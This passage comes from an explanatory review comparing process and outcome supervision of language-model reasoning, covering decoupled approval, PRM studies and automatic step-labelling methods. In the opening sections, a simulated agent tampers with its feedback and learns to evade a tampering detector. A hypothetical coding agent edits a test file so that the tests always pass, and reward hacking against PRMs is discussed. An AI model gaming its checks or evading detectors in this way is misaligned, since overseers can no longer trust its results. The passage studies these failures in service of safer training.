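The paper's remedy, decoupled approval, has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training applies the score only to the action the agent asked about. If the agent presses the button on 10% of steps, the displayed score is 1 point too high on average, whichever action the agent asks about. Working then scores 2 on average and pressing the button scores 1, so the true difference of 1 point is unchanged. The paper proves that the expected training update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

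The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score for every question. The researchers considered this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score for questions about those actions.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the displayed feedback was ever off by more than 10.

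| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring actions one at a time. Agents trained this way did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered with any they met on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The approval rows are for one learning algorithm; with another, the tampering rates were 26% and 12%. The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to shift the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. These figures are averages over two training runs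 in a simple world, and a program supplied the approval in place of a person.

### The same number from two sources

The approval scores in that experiment closely resembled advantages. The researchers first trained a network to predict the long-run return of each action in a version of the world with secure rewards. An action's score was its predicted return minus the average over all available actions. Moving the blocks could corrupt the displayed score but not the network's prediction, so the agent had nothing to gain by making its future rewards look better.

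If developers compute advantages from outcomes that the agent *can* influence, the incentive to tamper returns. For example, a coding agent might be rewarded for passing a set of tests. Before a certain step, 2 of 8 continuations pass. The step edits the test file so that the tests always pass, and afterwards all 8 do, so the step's advantage is +0.75. A single reward at the end would have spread the credit over everything the agent did. The advantage assigns it to the edit, so better credit assignment could make the agent learn to tamper sooner. A reviewer who read the edit before anyone ran the tests would presumably have rejected it.

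The theorem shows that the same policy maximises both advantages and outcome rewards. This makes advantages a sound substitute for outcome rewards when the goal is capability, but it also removes their safety benefit, because if that policy tampers under one, it tampers under the other. Making the agent care only about its next score doesn't help, because that score already includes a forecast of later consequences. Protection against tampering depends on the overseer anticipating the consequences of each step, an idea that the later method MONA develops.

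Having a person label the steps does not guarantee this. Uesato and colleagues point out that someone evaluating reasoning steps may simply judge them by their outcome. A reviewer who approves steps based on whether the tests pass, for example, is providing outcome supervision.

Decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the one it asks about, but a line of reasoning is both the step and the text the judge reads. A misleading line that sounds right can therefore raise its own score, much like the self-aggrandizing actions that the proof excludes. Step approval does not prevent this, because it removes only the reward for influencing the judge later.

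The protection can also reduce performance. Uesato and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the supervisor understands the task well enough for the most approved action to be the best one in the long run. A supervisor who can't foresee that a strange-looking step would work will mark it down, while an advantage computed from outcomes would reward it. A developer who uses only judgements made before the outcome is known therefore loses some performance. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* predicted that this loss, called the alignment tax, would be very high for long projects.

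## Controlled comparisons with human step labels

Two experiments with human step labels seem to disagree about whether step feedback improves a model's answers. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that process and outcome supervision led to about the same number of correct answers. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that process supervision led to clearly more, and concluded that it had a negative alignment tax.

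The scores from both studies are out of date. DeepMind used the grade-school problems of GSM8K, which *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) calls a saturated legacy benchmark. OpenAI used the 12,500 competition problems of MATH, on which its o1 model came close to a perfect score in December 2024, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). On the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues kept for testing, the best models now score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that gaps this small are within the measurement error. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of some newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, don't report a score on these problems. The studies are still useful for the difference they found between kinds of feedback.

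### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained two main policies from a 70-billion-parameter language model. The imitation policy learned to reproduce the human-written solutions to GSM8K's training problems, which the team counted as process supervision because people had written every step. The answer-trained policy started with five worked examples in its prompt, then learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each policy generated 96 solutions to each of 1,319 test problems, and the team took the most common answer for each problem.

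The imitation policy got 22.3% of the problems wrong and the answer-trained policy 23.5%, a difference of about 16 problems. Trace error (wrong steps behind a right answer) differed more, at 11.4% for the imitation policy and 19.8% for the answer-trained one.

Trace error is hard to measure because people often disagree about what counts as a mistake when the answer is right. The two people who checked each solution gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were sound. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If a mistake counts only when both people saw it, trace error falls to 4.8% for the imitation policy and 7.9% for the other policy. If one person is enough, the figures rise to 18.0% and 31.7%. The imitation policy does better either way, so the direction of the difference is more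 reliable than its size.

The team used the step labels to train a PRM, not either policy, and the PRM then helped to choose among the imitation policy's solutions. To make the most of a small budget, the researchers picked training problems that the imitation policy's majority vote got wrong and took three solutions to each. Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. That left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

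The ORM's training set was far larger, because a program could label 96 solutions to every training problem by checking the answers. The team judged the human dataset too small to train a PRM from scratch, so it trained the finished ORM further on the step labels. The PRM therefore also benefited from all the outcome labels.

At test time, the system weighted each solution's vote by its reward-model score and kept the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

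| Policy | How the system chose a solution | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-trained | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Answer-trained | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |

Both reward models substantially reduced both kinds of error. The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so they show what the step labels added. The PRM got about nine more test problems right than the ORM, and it had trace errors in about two fewer of the 200 solutions that people checked. Either difference could easily be chance. The much larger gap in trace error between the two policies came from imitating human solutions, so it is little evidence about the value of labelling steps.

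Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason why the ORM did so well. In its training data, every line of a solution with a wrong final answer was labelled incorrect, but the trained ORM often scored the sound early lines of such solutions as correct. Across all steps in the validation set, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the kind of labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics.

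*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same effect. Its 4-billion-parameter reward model writes out its reasoning about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that prediction. After learning from 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, the model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, higher than every trained PRM in the comparison. ProcessBench uses human step labels to test how well models find mistakes. A capable model can therefore learn to check steps without training on step labels, at least in mathematics.

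The DeepMind team also trained policies on reward-model scores, and the choice between ORM and PRM again made little difference. When training started from the imitation policy, the ORM reduced final-answer error to 12.7% and trace error to 3.4%, while the PRM gave 12.9% and 3.8%. Replacing the answer check with the ORM made a larger difference for policies that had started from five examples, cutting trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

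Two smaller tests checked how far the scores could be trusted. When the system could decline the 30% of questions with the lowest PRM scores, the imitation policy's final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Using ORM scores instead gave a similar fivefold reduction for this policy, but only a threefold reduction for the answer-trained policy. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which were unlike the training problems, every system got between 60% and 70% wrong, and neither kind of supervision had a clear advantage.

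### OpenAI's comparison on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They started with the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on mathematical writing. They built their large reward models and their generator (the policy) from the resulting model, and kept the generator fixed throughout.

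Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. They had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before starting the main phase. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method.

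Labelling random solutions would have wasted much of this effort on obvious mistakes, so after a short first phase the team chose which solutions to label, working in ten rounds. In each round, the generator wrote many solutions, the best PRM so far scored them, and people labelled the "convincing wrong answers", which had a high score but a wrong final answer. The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, so a person who found the mistake was correcting a known error. The team then retrained the PRM for the next round. Only 13% of the solutions from these rounds ended in a correct answer, although 74% of the labelled steps were correct. Selecting solutions this way requires an answer key, so even the best-known process supervision dataset depended on outcome data.

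Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM on 100 random solutions per problem, labeled by an automatic answer check. For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and each method picked one. They reported that the PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's on 72.4% and the majority vote's on 69.6%. The PRM led the ORM by 29 problems, and this lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased.

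More solutions make it more likely that at least one is correct, but also that at least one is wrong and still scored highly by the reward model. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM did slightly worse as the number of solutions rose, while the PRM's performance stayed about the same. The PRM could also pick out rare correct solutions. One problem asks for the simplest form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which is −√3. The generator solved it about once in a thousand attempts, and the PRM gave its highest score to a correct solution.

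The PRM also made mistakes, often involving counting. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM missed an error in the generator's solution, which counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and gave 1/6. Bob's bag has two balls of the matching colour after Alice's move, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

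GPT-4 might have seen some MATH problems during its original training, so the team also tested the methods on exams released afterwards, including Advanced Placement (AP) tests for American high-school students and the AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
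| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, so memorised problems can't explain its lead. Part of its advantage over the ORM is due to the ORM transferring badly, as it did worse than a simple majority vote on all three AP exams.

### The synthetic experiment

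The main comparison didn't isolate the effect of step labels. The PRM was trained on solutions selected for being convincing but wrong, while the ORM was trained on more than ten times as many randomly sampled solutions. Adding PRM800K's solutions to the training data didn't improve the ORM. The ORM's labels also came from checking only the final answer, so solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were labeled correct.

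Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. It labelled solutions for much smaller reward models, whose original training had used about 200 times less computing power. The small models all learned from the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and only the labels differed:

- Step labels marked each step as correct up to the first one that the large PRM gave more than a 20% chance of being wrong.
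- Whole-solution verdicts marked a solution as correct only if the large PRM found no wrong step in it.
- Answer checks marked a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key.

The small models trained on step labels were the best at choosing among 500 solutions, at every dataset size. Training on whole-solution verdicts worked noticeably better than training on answer checks, presumably because the verdicts didn't reward solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

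The comparison between step labels and whole-solution verdicts is the cleanest in either study. The same judge assessed the same solutions, and the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. That location evidently helped, which supports the view that step feedback makes credit assignment easier. The comparison with answer checks is harder to interpret because labels from the large PRM, unlike answer checks, pass on some of what it learned from 800,000 human judgements.

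The team also used this setup to test its method of choosing solutions to label. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions the team then selected, 80% were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, the team estimated that this method was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. Both methods used process supervision, so the estimate doesn't show that process supervision needs less data than outcome supervision. Retraining the small model along the way made the results unstable, for reasons the team couldn't identify, and brought no further gain.

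### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues attributed the apparent conflict mainly to the number of labels. In their synthetic experiment, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and larger amounts of process supervision did better. DeepMind's reward models fit the first of these findings. The PRM was trained on 1,560 step-labelled solutions and the ORM on roughly 683,000 outcome-labelled ones.

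The difficulty of the problems may matter too. If 95% of a model's attempts at a problem fail, another failure is expected, so an outcome label carries only about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 0.72 bits if 20% fail. The location of the first mistake in a 16-line solution can add up to 4 bits. Step labels should therefore have a larger advantage on MATH than on the easier GSM8K.

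The evidence for difficulty is weaker than the evidence for the number of labels. Lightman and colleagues found a gap between the PRM and the ORM at every level of difficulty within MATH, and on the newer exams the gap was smallest for the AMC questions, which were the hardest. A later retest also points towards the number of labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained PRMs and ORMs from the same starting models on PRM800K. The PRMs were better at choosing solutions to GSM8K problems as well as MATH problems, so step labels can help on easy problems if there are enough of them. (The starting models were also newer than DeepMind's, which may have helped.)

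Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision in DeepMind's study reached similar error rates with less data, while Uesato and colleagues, who ran the study, write that outcome supervision did so with less labelling. Uesato and colleagues counted the tokens people have to write, which is one to four for a final answer and hundreds for a full solution. Lightman and colleagues don't explain their count, but they may have meant the number of solutions with labels, which was far smaller for the PRM. That count would leave out the outcome labels used to train the ORM from which the PRM started. It would also treat a label that a program produces instantly as equal to one that needs a trained person.

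Outcome supervision is much cheaper for a developer with an answer key. OpenAI's ORM needed no new human labels, while the PRM needed hundreds of thousands. Without an answer key, the difference mostly disappears. Lightman and colleagues point out that someone judging a solution without knowing the answer must look for its first mistake anyway, so reporting where it is takes little extra work. Easily checked answers made mathematics convenient for the experiment, but they also make process supervision look more expensive than it would be for many other tasks.

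### Testing the negative alignment tax

When OpenAI announced the results, it said it had trained a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but only its reward models had learned from step labels. The gain was therefore measured on a system that generates up to 1,860 solutions to a problem and selects one, which would be too expensive for most products. The PRM's performance held up as the number of solutions grew, which is mildly reassuring about reward hacking, but searching through a fixed generator's solutions is a much weaker test than training a policy to raise the PRM's score.

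Within those limits, the performance gain on mathematics seems real. The synthetic experiment used matched training data, and Lee and colleagues found the same ordering with open models. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) also used PRM800K with open models, but trained only on the dataset's easier problems. Their best reward model learned from both step and outcome labels, and beat models that learned from either alone. When they repeated the test with automatic step labels derived from final answers, adding outcome labels brought no significant gain. They took this as a sign that human step labels differ substantially from automatic ones.

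However, the gain depends on the type of reward model. The reward models in both original studies gave a score directly. Lee and colleagues also trained reward models that write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. These did better overall, and their outcome-supervised version slightly outperformed the process-supervised one, even on mathematics with human step labels. A developer who uses this kind of reward model and only wants correct answers would have little reason to pay for step labels.

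OpenAI limited its claim to mathematics, and evidence from other fields is less favourable. Lee and colleagues tested reward models on questions from 14 fields, including law and health. Direct-scoring PRMs did no better than ORMs, and the outcome-supervised models that wrote out their checks did best. A language model had produced the step labels for these fields, so the result isn't a fair test of human labels. When the researchers randomly changed some of the human labels in PRM800K, the direct-scoring PRM became much less accurate, so poor labels could account for part of the result. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a PRM trained on automatic labels, which beat the ORM on MATH but not consistently on science questions or programming, where it had no step labels to learn from.

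Lee and colleagues also attribute the PRMs' poor performance to solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Such solutions made up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, and PRMs tended to reject them because they are trained to treat everything after a mistake as wrong. These rejections count as errors when solutions are graded by their final answers, but someone looking for errors in the reasoning would want a reward model to reject at least some of these solutions.

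The safety half of the claim has much less support. When OpenAI's announcement appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected, fairly, that the experiments were about improving capabilities and explored safety only "by drawing an analogy". DeepMind did measure the quality of reasoning, but the trace errors of 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM are too close to show a benefit from step labels. OpenAI could have measured trace error in the solutions its two large reward models selected, since its trained labellers had already worked through 75,000 solutions.

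## Replacing human step labels with automatic ones

OpenAI needed mathematics and physics PhD students to label the steps in solutions to high-school competition problems, and people who can do this work are scarce. Hunter Lightman said in a 2023 talk on OpenAI's forum that human data doesn't scale well because its cost rises in proportion to the amount. He expected Olympiad problems to require even rarer experts at higher prices.

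Lightman thought synthetic data could help, but called the results so far inconclusive. A large model could label steps for small ones, as in OpenAI's synthetic experiment, but the experiment didn't show how to improve the large model itself. When the team gave a base model obviously wrong mathematics, the model often labeled it correct.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into the same shortage of expertise in *ProcessBench* when they hired people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first error in AI-written solutions. The annotators hesitated on Olympiad problems when they were unsure how to solve them themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on fewer than half of the faulty solutions kept from the hardest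 set.

### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human annotator with a language model and an answer key. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which a program can estimate.

1. A policy writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. The team sampled 15 from each of two models and removed duplicates.
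2. Another model, the completer, starts from the end of the solution's first step and writes eight continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. A program compares the eight answers with the key and converts the result into a label for that step.
4. The completer and the program repeat this for every later step.
5. A reward model learns to predict the labels from the problem and the steps so far.

The team tried two kinds of label in the third stage. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer.

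A ProcessBench problem shows how these continuation labels can differ from a person's judgement. The task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). This is false, because the two sides have opposite signs, and it leads to n = 28 instead of the correct 152. Suppose a completer writes eight continuations from the false claim. Six keep the error and end with 28, while two correct it and reach 152. The hard label is 1, so the reward model is trained to rate the step as good. The soft label is 2/8, or 0.25. A correct first step on a problem that the completer solves a quarter of the time would typically get the same two labels.

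Sampling more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to receive a positive hard label. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one continuation will succeed in 34% of cases with four samples and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, but their accuracy fell as the number of continuations grew, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. With a smaller completer, the hard labels were right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the program that Li and colleagues had used to match steps against successful solutions.

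From 256 solutions to each GSM8K problem, the resulting PRM chose a correct one 93.2% of the time, against 91.8% for an ORM and 88.0% for a majority vote. On the 500 MATH test problems, with solutions from a different policy, the figures were 47.0%, 45.3% and 45.4%. The PRM also beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels. Wang and colleagues suggested this was because their dataset was four times larger and because OpenAI's labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which looked different from those of the open models they were testing.

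The team then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the PRM to give a reward at the end of every step. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a small open model already trained on worked solutions, got the final answer right on a single attempt.

| Further training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
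| Imitating its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with Math-Shepherd's step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Without any human step labels, step rewards improved on the ORM's result by about two percentage points. However, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the improved policy's solutions. On MATH, it picked a correct one 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. The researchers thought the PRM was now too weak for the policy. Reward hacking could also have contributed, since the policy had just learned to write steps that this kind of reward model scored highly.

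### Searching for the first error

Sampling eight continuations for every step of a 16-step solution requires 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google, 2024) reduces this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. The algorithm only has to locate the first error, so it uses binary search, which halves the range of possible locations with each check.

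Suppose the first error is in step 7. OmegaPRM samples eight continuations from the end of step 8, and none reaches the right answer, so the error must be in the first eight steps. It then samples eight from the end of step 4, eight from step 6 and eight from step 7. Some from steps 4 and 6 succeed, but none from step 7 do. OmegaPRM has therefore found the error with four checks and 32 continuations.

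The search assumes that a policy can't recover from a mistake. If even one continuation from step 8 had corrected the error and reached the right answer, OmegaPRM would have treated the first eight steps as sound and looked for the error among the last eight. The researchers acknowledged that their labels were noisy, and they reduced the noise by leaving out problems that were very easy or very hard for the model.

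OmegaPRM also saves its continuations and searches them for errors. It favours wrong ones that started from a point where most attempts succeed. The team took this idea from OpenAI's practice of labelling convincing wrong answers. OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step separately with the same computing budget. The team trained on 1.5 million of them.

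Automatic labeling can use steps that wouldn't make sense to a reader. Luo and colleagues split each solution by length into about 16 pieces and counted any run of consecutive tokens as a step. They suspected that a process reward model doesn't need steps divided by meaning. A program can label such pieces, but a person can hardly judge a step that might stop halfway through an equation.

Luo and colleagues reported that their method raised the accuracy of a version of Gemini Pro on MATH from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from plain majority voting over 64 solutions, which scored 67.2% on its own. Weighting the votes with OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. They noted that the method still needs problems with known answers, so it doesn't extend to open-ended tasks.

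### Choosing answers and finding errors

Both teams concluded that automatic labels could outperform human ones, but they measured final answers. ProcessBench measures whether a model can find the first wrong step. It contains 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. The score is the harmonic mean of how often a model locates the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts one with no errors, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

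Zheng and colleagues presented the benchmark as a step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to judge. They selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, the share with faulty reasoning was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Continuation labels are therefore likely to be least reliable on hard problems, where a continuation that reaches the right answer is weaker evidence that the steps before it were sound.

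In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team at Alibaba, compared the sources of labels directly. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on continuation labels, on verdicts from a larger language model acting as a judge, and on OpenAI's human labels. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection averaged over seven sets of problems.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
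|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best score for finding errors and used the least data. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because the labels from continuations and from the judge cover the same solutions. The judge's labels gave worse results on grade-school problems but much better ones on Omni-MATH, with a score of 36.1 compared with 19.8 for continuations.

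Qwen's two automatic datasets and the human one ranked in the opposite order on Best-of-8. This ranking means little, because the differences were small and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs. But a developer who looked only at this test would have had no reason to pay for human labels.

Best-of-N evaluation can mislead because a PRM can score higher by accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues examined the 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind in ProcessBench. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels did so in 28.2%. They also found that four publicly released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score largely determines how a solution ranks, and the final step usually contains the answer,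 so these PRMs were behaving much like ORMs.

Consensus filtering, the researchers' remedy, keeps a solution only if the continuations and the model judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and training on those alone worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. For continuation labels, the best rule was to call a step good if any of eight continuations succeeded, even though this hard label would accept the false claim about cosines. Requiring more successes made the PRM worse on both tests, probably because it rejected too many sound steps on hard problems.

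The team's largest PRM, which used consensus filtering, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while an ORM of the same size scored 38.9. On best-of-8, the PRM scored 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%, so the PRM's much better error detection improved final-answer accuracy very little.

A PRM that is better at judging steps isn't necessarily good at forecasting success. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) used Qwen's smaller PRM to decide which partial solutions to extend. On 23 problems, this took more compute than best-of-N but didn't produce a statistically significant improvement. The PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success and became less reliable later in a solution.

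### Reward models that write a critique

The PRMs described so far give a score directly, whereas a generative PRM writes an assessment of the step before judging it correct or incorrect. The 2025 survey by Zheng and colleagues calls these two stages "think" and "judge". Results on ProcessBench had already suggested that writing an assessment first would help. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, scored 71.5 when prompted to criticise solutions. On the cosine problem, it tested the false identity with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the step with the first error.

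*GenPRM* (2025) describes a PRM that reasons about each step and checks it with code. Its performance improves when it uses more computation to judge, but it needs more computation than a direct-scoring PRM, which only gives a score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, which was trained on about 1% of the human labels in PRM800K and still beat direct-scoring PRMs on ProcessBench. A model that can already reason about mathematics may need only a few human labels to learn what people count as an error.

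In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave a critique-writing PRM the whole solution, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps. The PRM checks whether each step is consistent with earlier steps, valid in itself, relevant to the problem and used sensibly later. The team trained it on a stronger model's analyses of solutions with planted errors, then on difficult examples from PRM800K. Showing it the later steps reduced the share of cases where it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%.

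That improvement compromises on Ought's aim of having supervisors approve a decision before they know how it turned out, since GPRM scores the early steps with the end of the solution already available. The team chose this design partly because a step may look flawed until later reasoning uses it.

General models can also act as judges, and *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent ones. The table combines its ProcessBench results with those from the Qwen team and the GPRM paper.

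| Model | How it judges | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | Prompted critic | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, extended thinking | Prompted critic | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended thinking | Prompted critic | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5, extended thinking | Prompted critic | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Direct score | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Trained critique | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | Trained critique | 74.3 |
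| Math-Shepherd-7B | Direct score | 31.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which learned to check steps from outcome labels alone, would come second with 85.2. Surprisingly, o1-mini still leads. The teams used different set-ups, and some of the remaining gap may reflect disagreement over what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues warned that some labels on the harder problems may be wrong. GPT-5.5 seems stricter than human annotators. On faulty solutions from Sun and colleagues' own benchmark of science and logic problems, it flagged a step before the first error the annotators had marked 41.7% of the time.

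### Labels from a model's own confidence

The newest methods label steps without continuations or a judge. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took step labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a probability and sends the token to the few with the highest. Deng and colleagues treated a high total probability for the selected experts as a sign of confidence.

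For step i, they calculated the average of this total over the whole step (M), its average over the opening tokens (H) and its standard deviation within the step (D). They rescaled each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the solution and combined them:

C_i = M_i + H_i − D_i.

A step with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 gets 1.3, while one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 gets −0.6. The team then trained an ordinary PRM to predict these numbers from the text, so that it could score solutions by models without experts.

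The researchers tested the new PRM by having a model rewrite its solution from the step the PRM scored lowest. Across five models and six sets of tasks, including programming and logic, the new PRM came first or tied for first in all 30 combinations. It beat the best rival PRM by an average of between 1.4 and 1.7 points. The rivals included a PRM trained on continuation labels.

These are useful gains for labels that take almost no resources to produce, but they don't establish that the labels identify errors. The evidence that routing tracks the quality of steps comes from comparisons with other PRMs' scores, and in mathematics, one of those PRMs was trained mainly on continuation labels. Because scores are rescaled within each solution, even a flawless one has a lowest-scoring step. The labels therefore rank the steps of a solution, which is enough to decide where to start rewriting, but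 they can't show whether it contains a mistake.

One rival PRM learned from another signal of this kind, a measure of how much each step reveals about the target answer. Gadetsky and colleagues trained their PRM without step labels or answer keys.

### What happened to human approval

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. With continuation labels, people still supply the answer key, as they do for outcome supervision, but nobody has to understand or approve the steps. A continuation label estimates a step's value, so it can reward tampering, as in the earlier example of the edited test file. Routing labels don't depend on the answer, but they reward confidence, and a model can be confident about a false identity.

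Some automatic methods still judge whether a step is correct. Model judges and generative PRMs check each step for errors and write critiques that a person can read and dispute. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a PRM that writes a reason before its verdict on each step. It is trained without answer keys by using more computation for verification. Sun and colleagues tested FoVer, a PRM trained on labels from formal verification software, which checks the logic. It scored 51.5 on ProcessBench, well above Math-Shepherd but below the best judges.

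Human labels are still useful. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step annotations remained particularly important for ProcessBench, where a PRM trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low. ThinkPRM and GPRM both used some of the human labels that OpenAI paid for in 2023.

These methods make human approval indirect. People label a small sample, which researchers use to train a judge or to check that it agrees with the human labels. This could preserve much of the safety benefit if the judge stays reliable on work that nobody has labelled. Results outside mathematics are less encouraging. Sun and colleagues tested models on 3,595 science and logic solutions. The best PRM scored 37.4, while Gemini 3.8 Flash with extended thinking scored 64.4. In faulty solutions, the four strongest PRMs missed the first error about 53% of the time on average,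 compared with about 27% for the four strongest general models.

Checking a judge takes far fewer labels than training one on human verdicts alone. ProcessBench has 3,400 labelled solutions for checking judges, while PRM800K has 75,000 for training them. But checking still requires people who can find the errors, and ProcessBench's annotators already relied on reference solutions.

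## Experiments that train models on step rewards

Training a policy against a PRM is a harder test of the PRM than best-of-N selection, because each update makes the kinds of steps it overrates more common. Training with Math-Shepherd's step rewards beat training with an ORM by about two points. Later experiments, nearly all on small open models, produced larger gains in some set-ups and complete collapse in others.

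### Step rewards in GRPO

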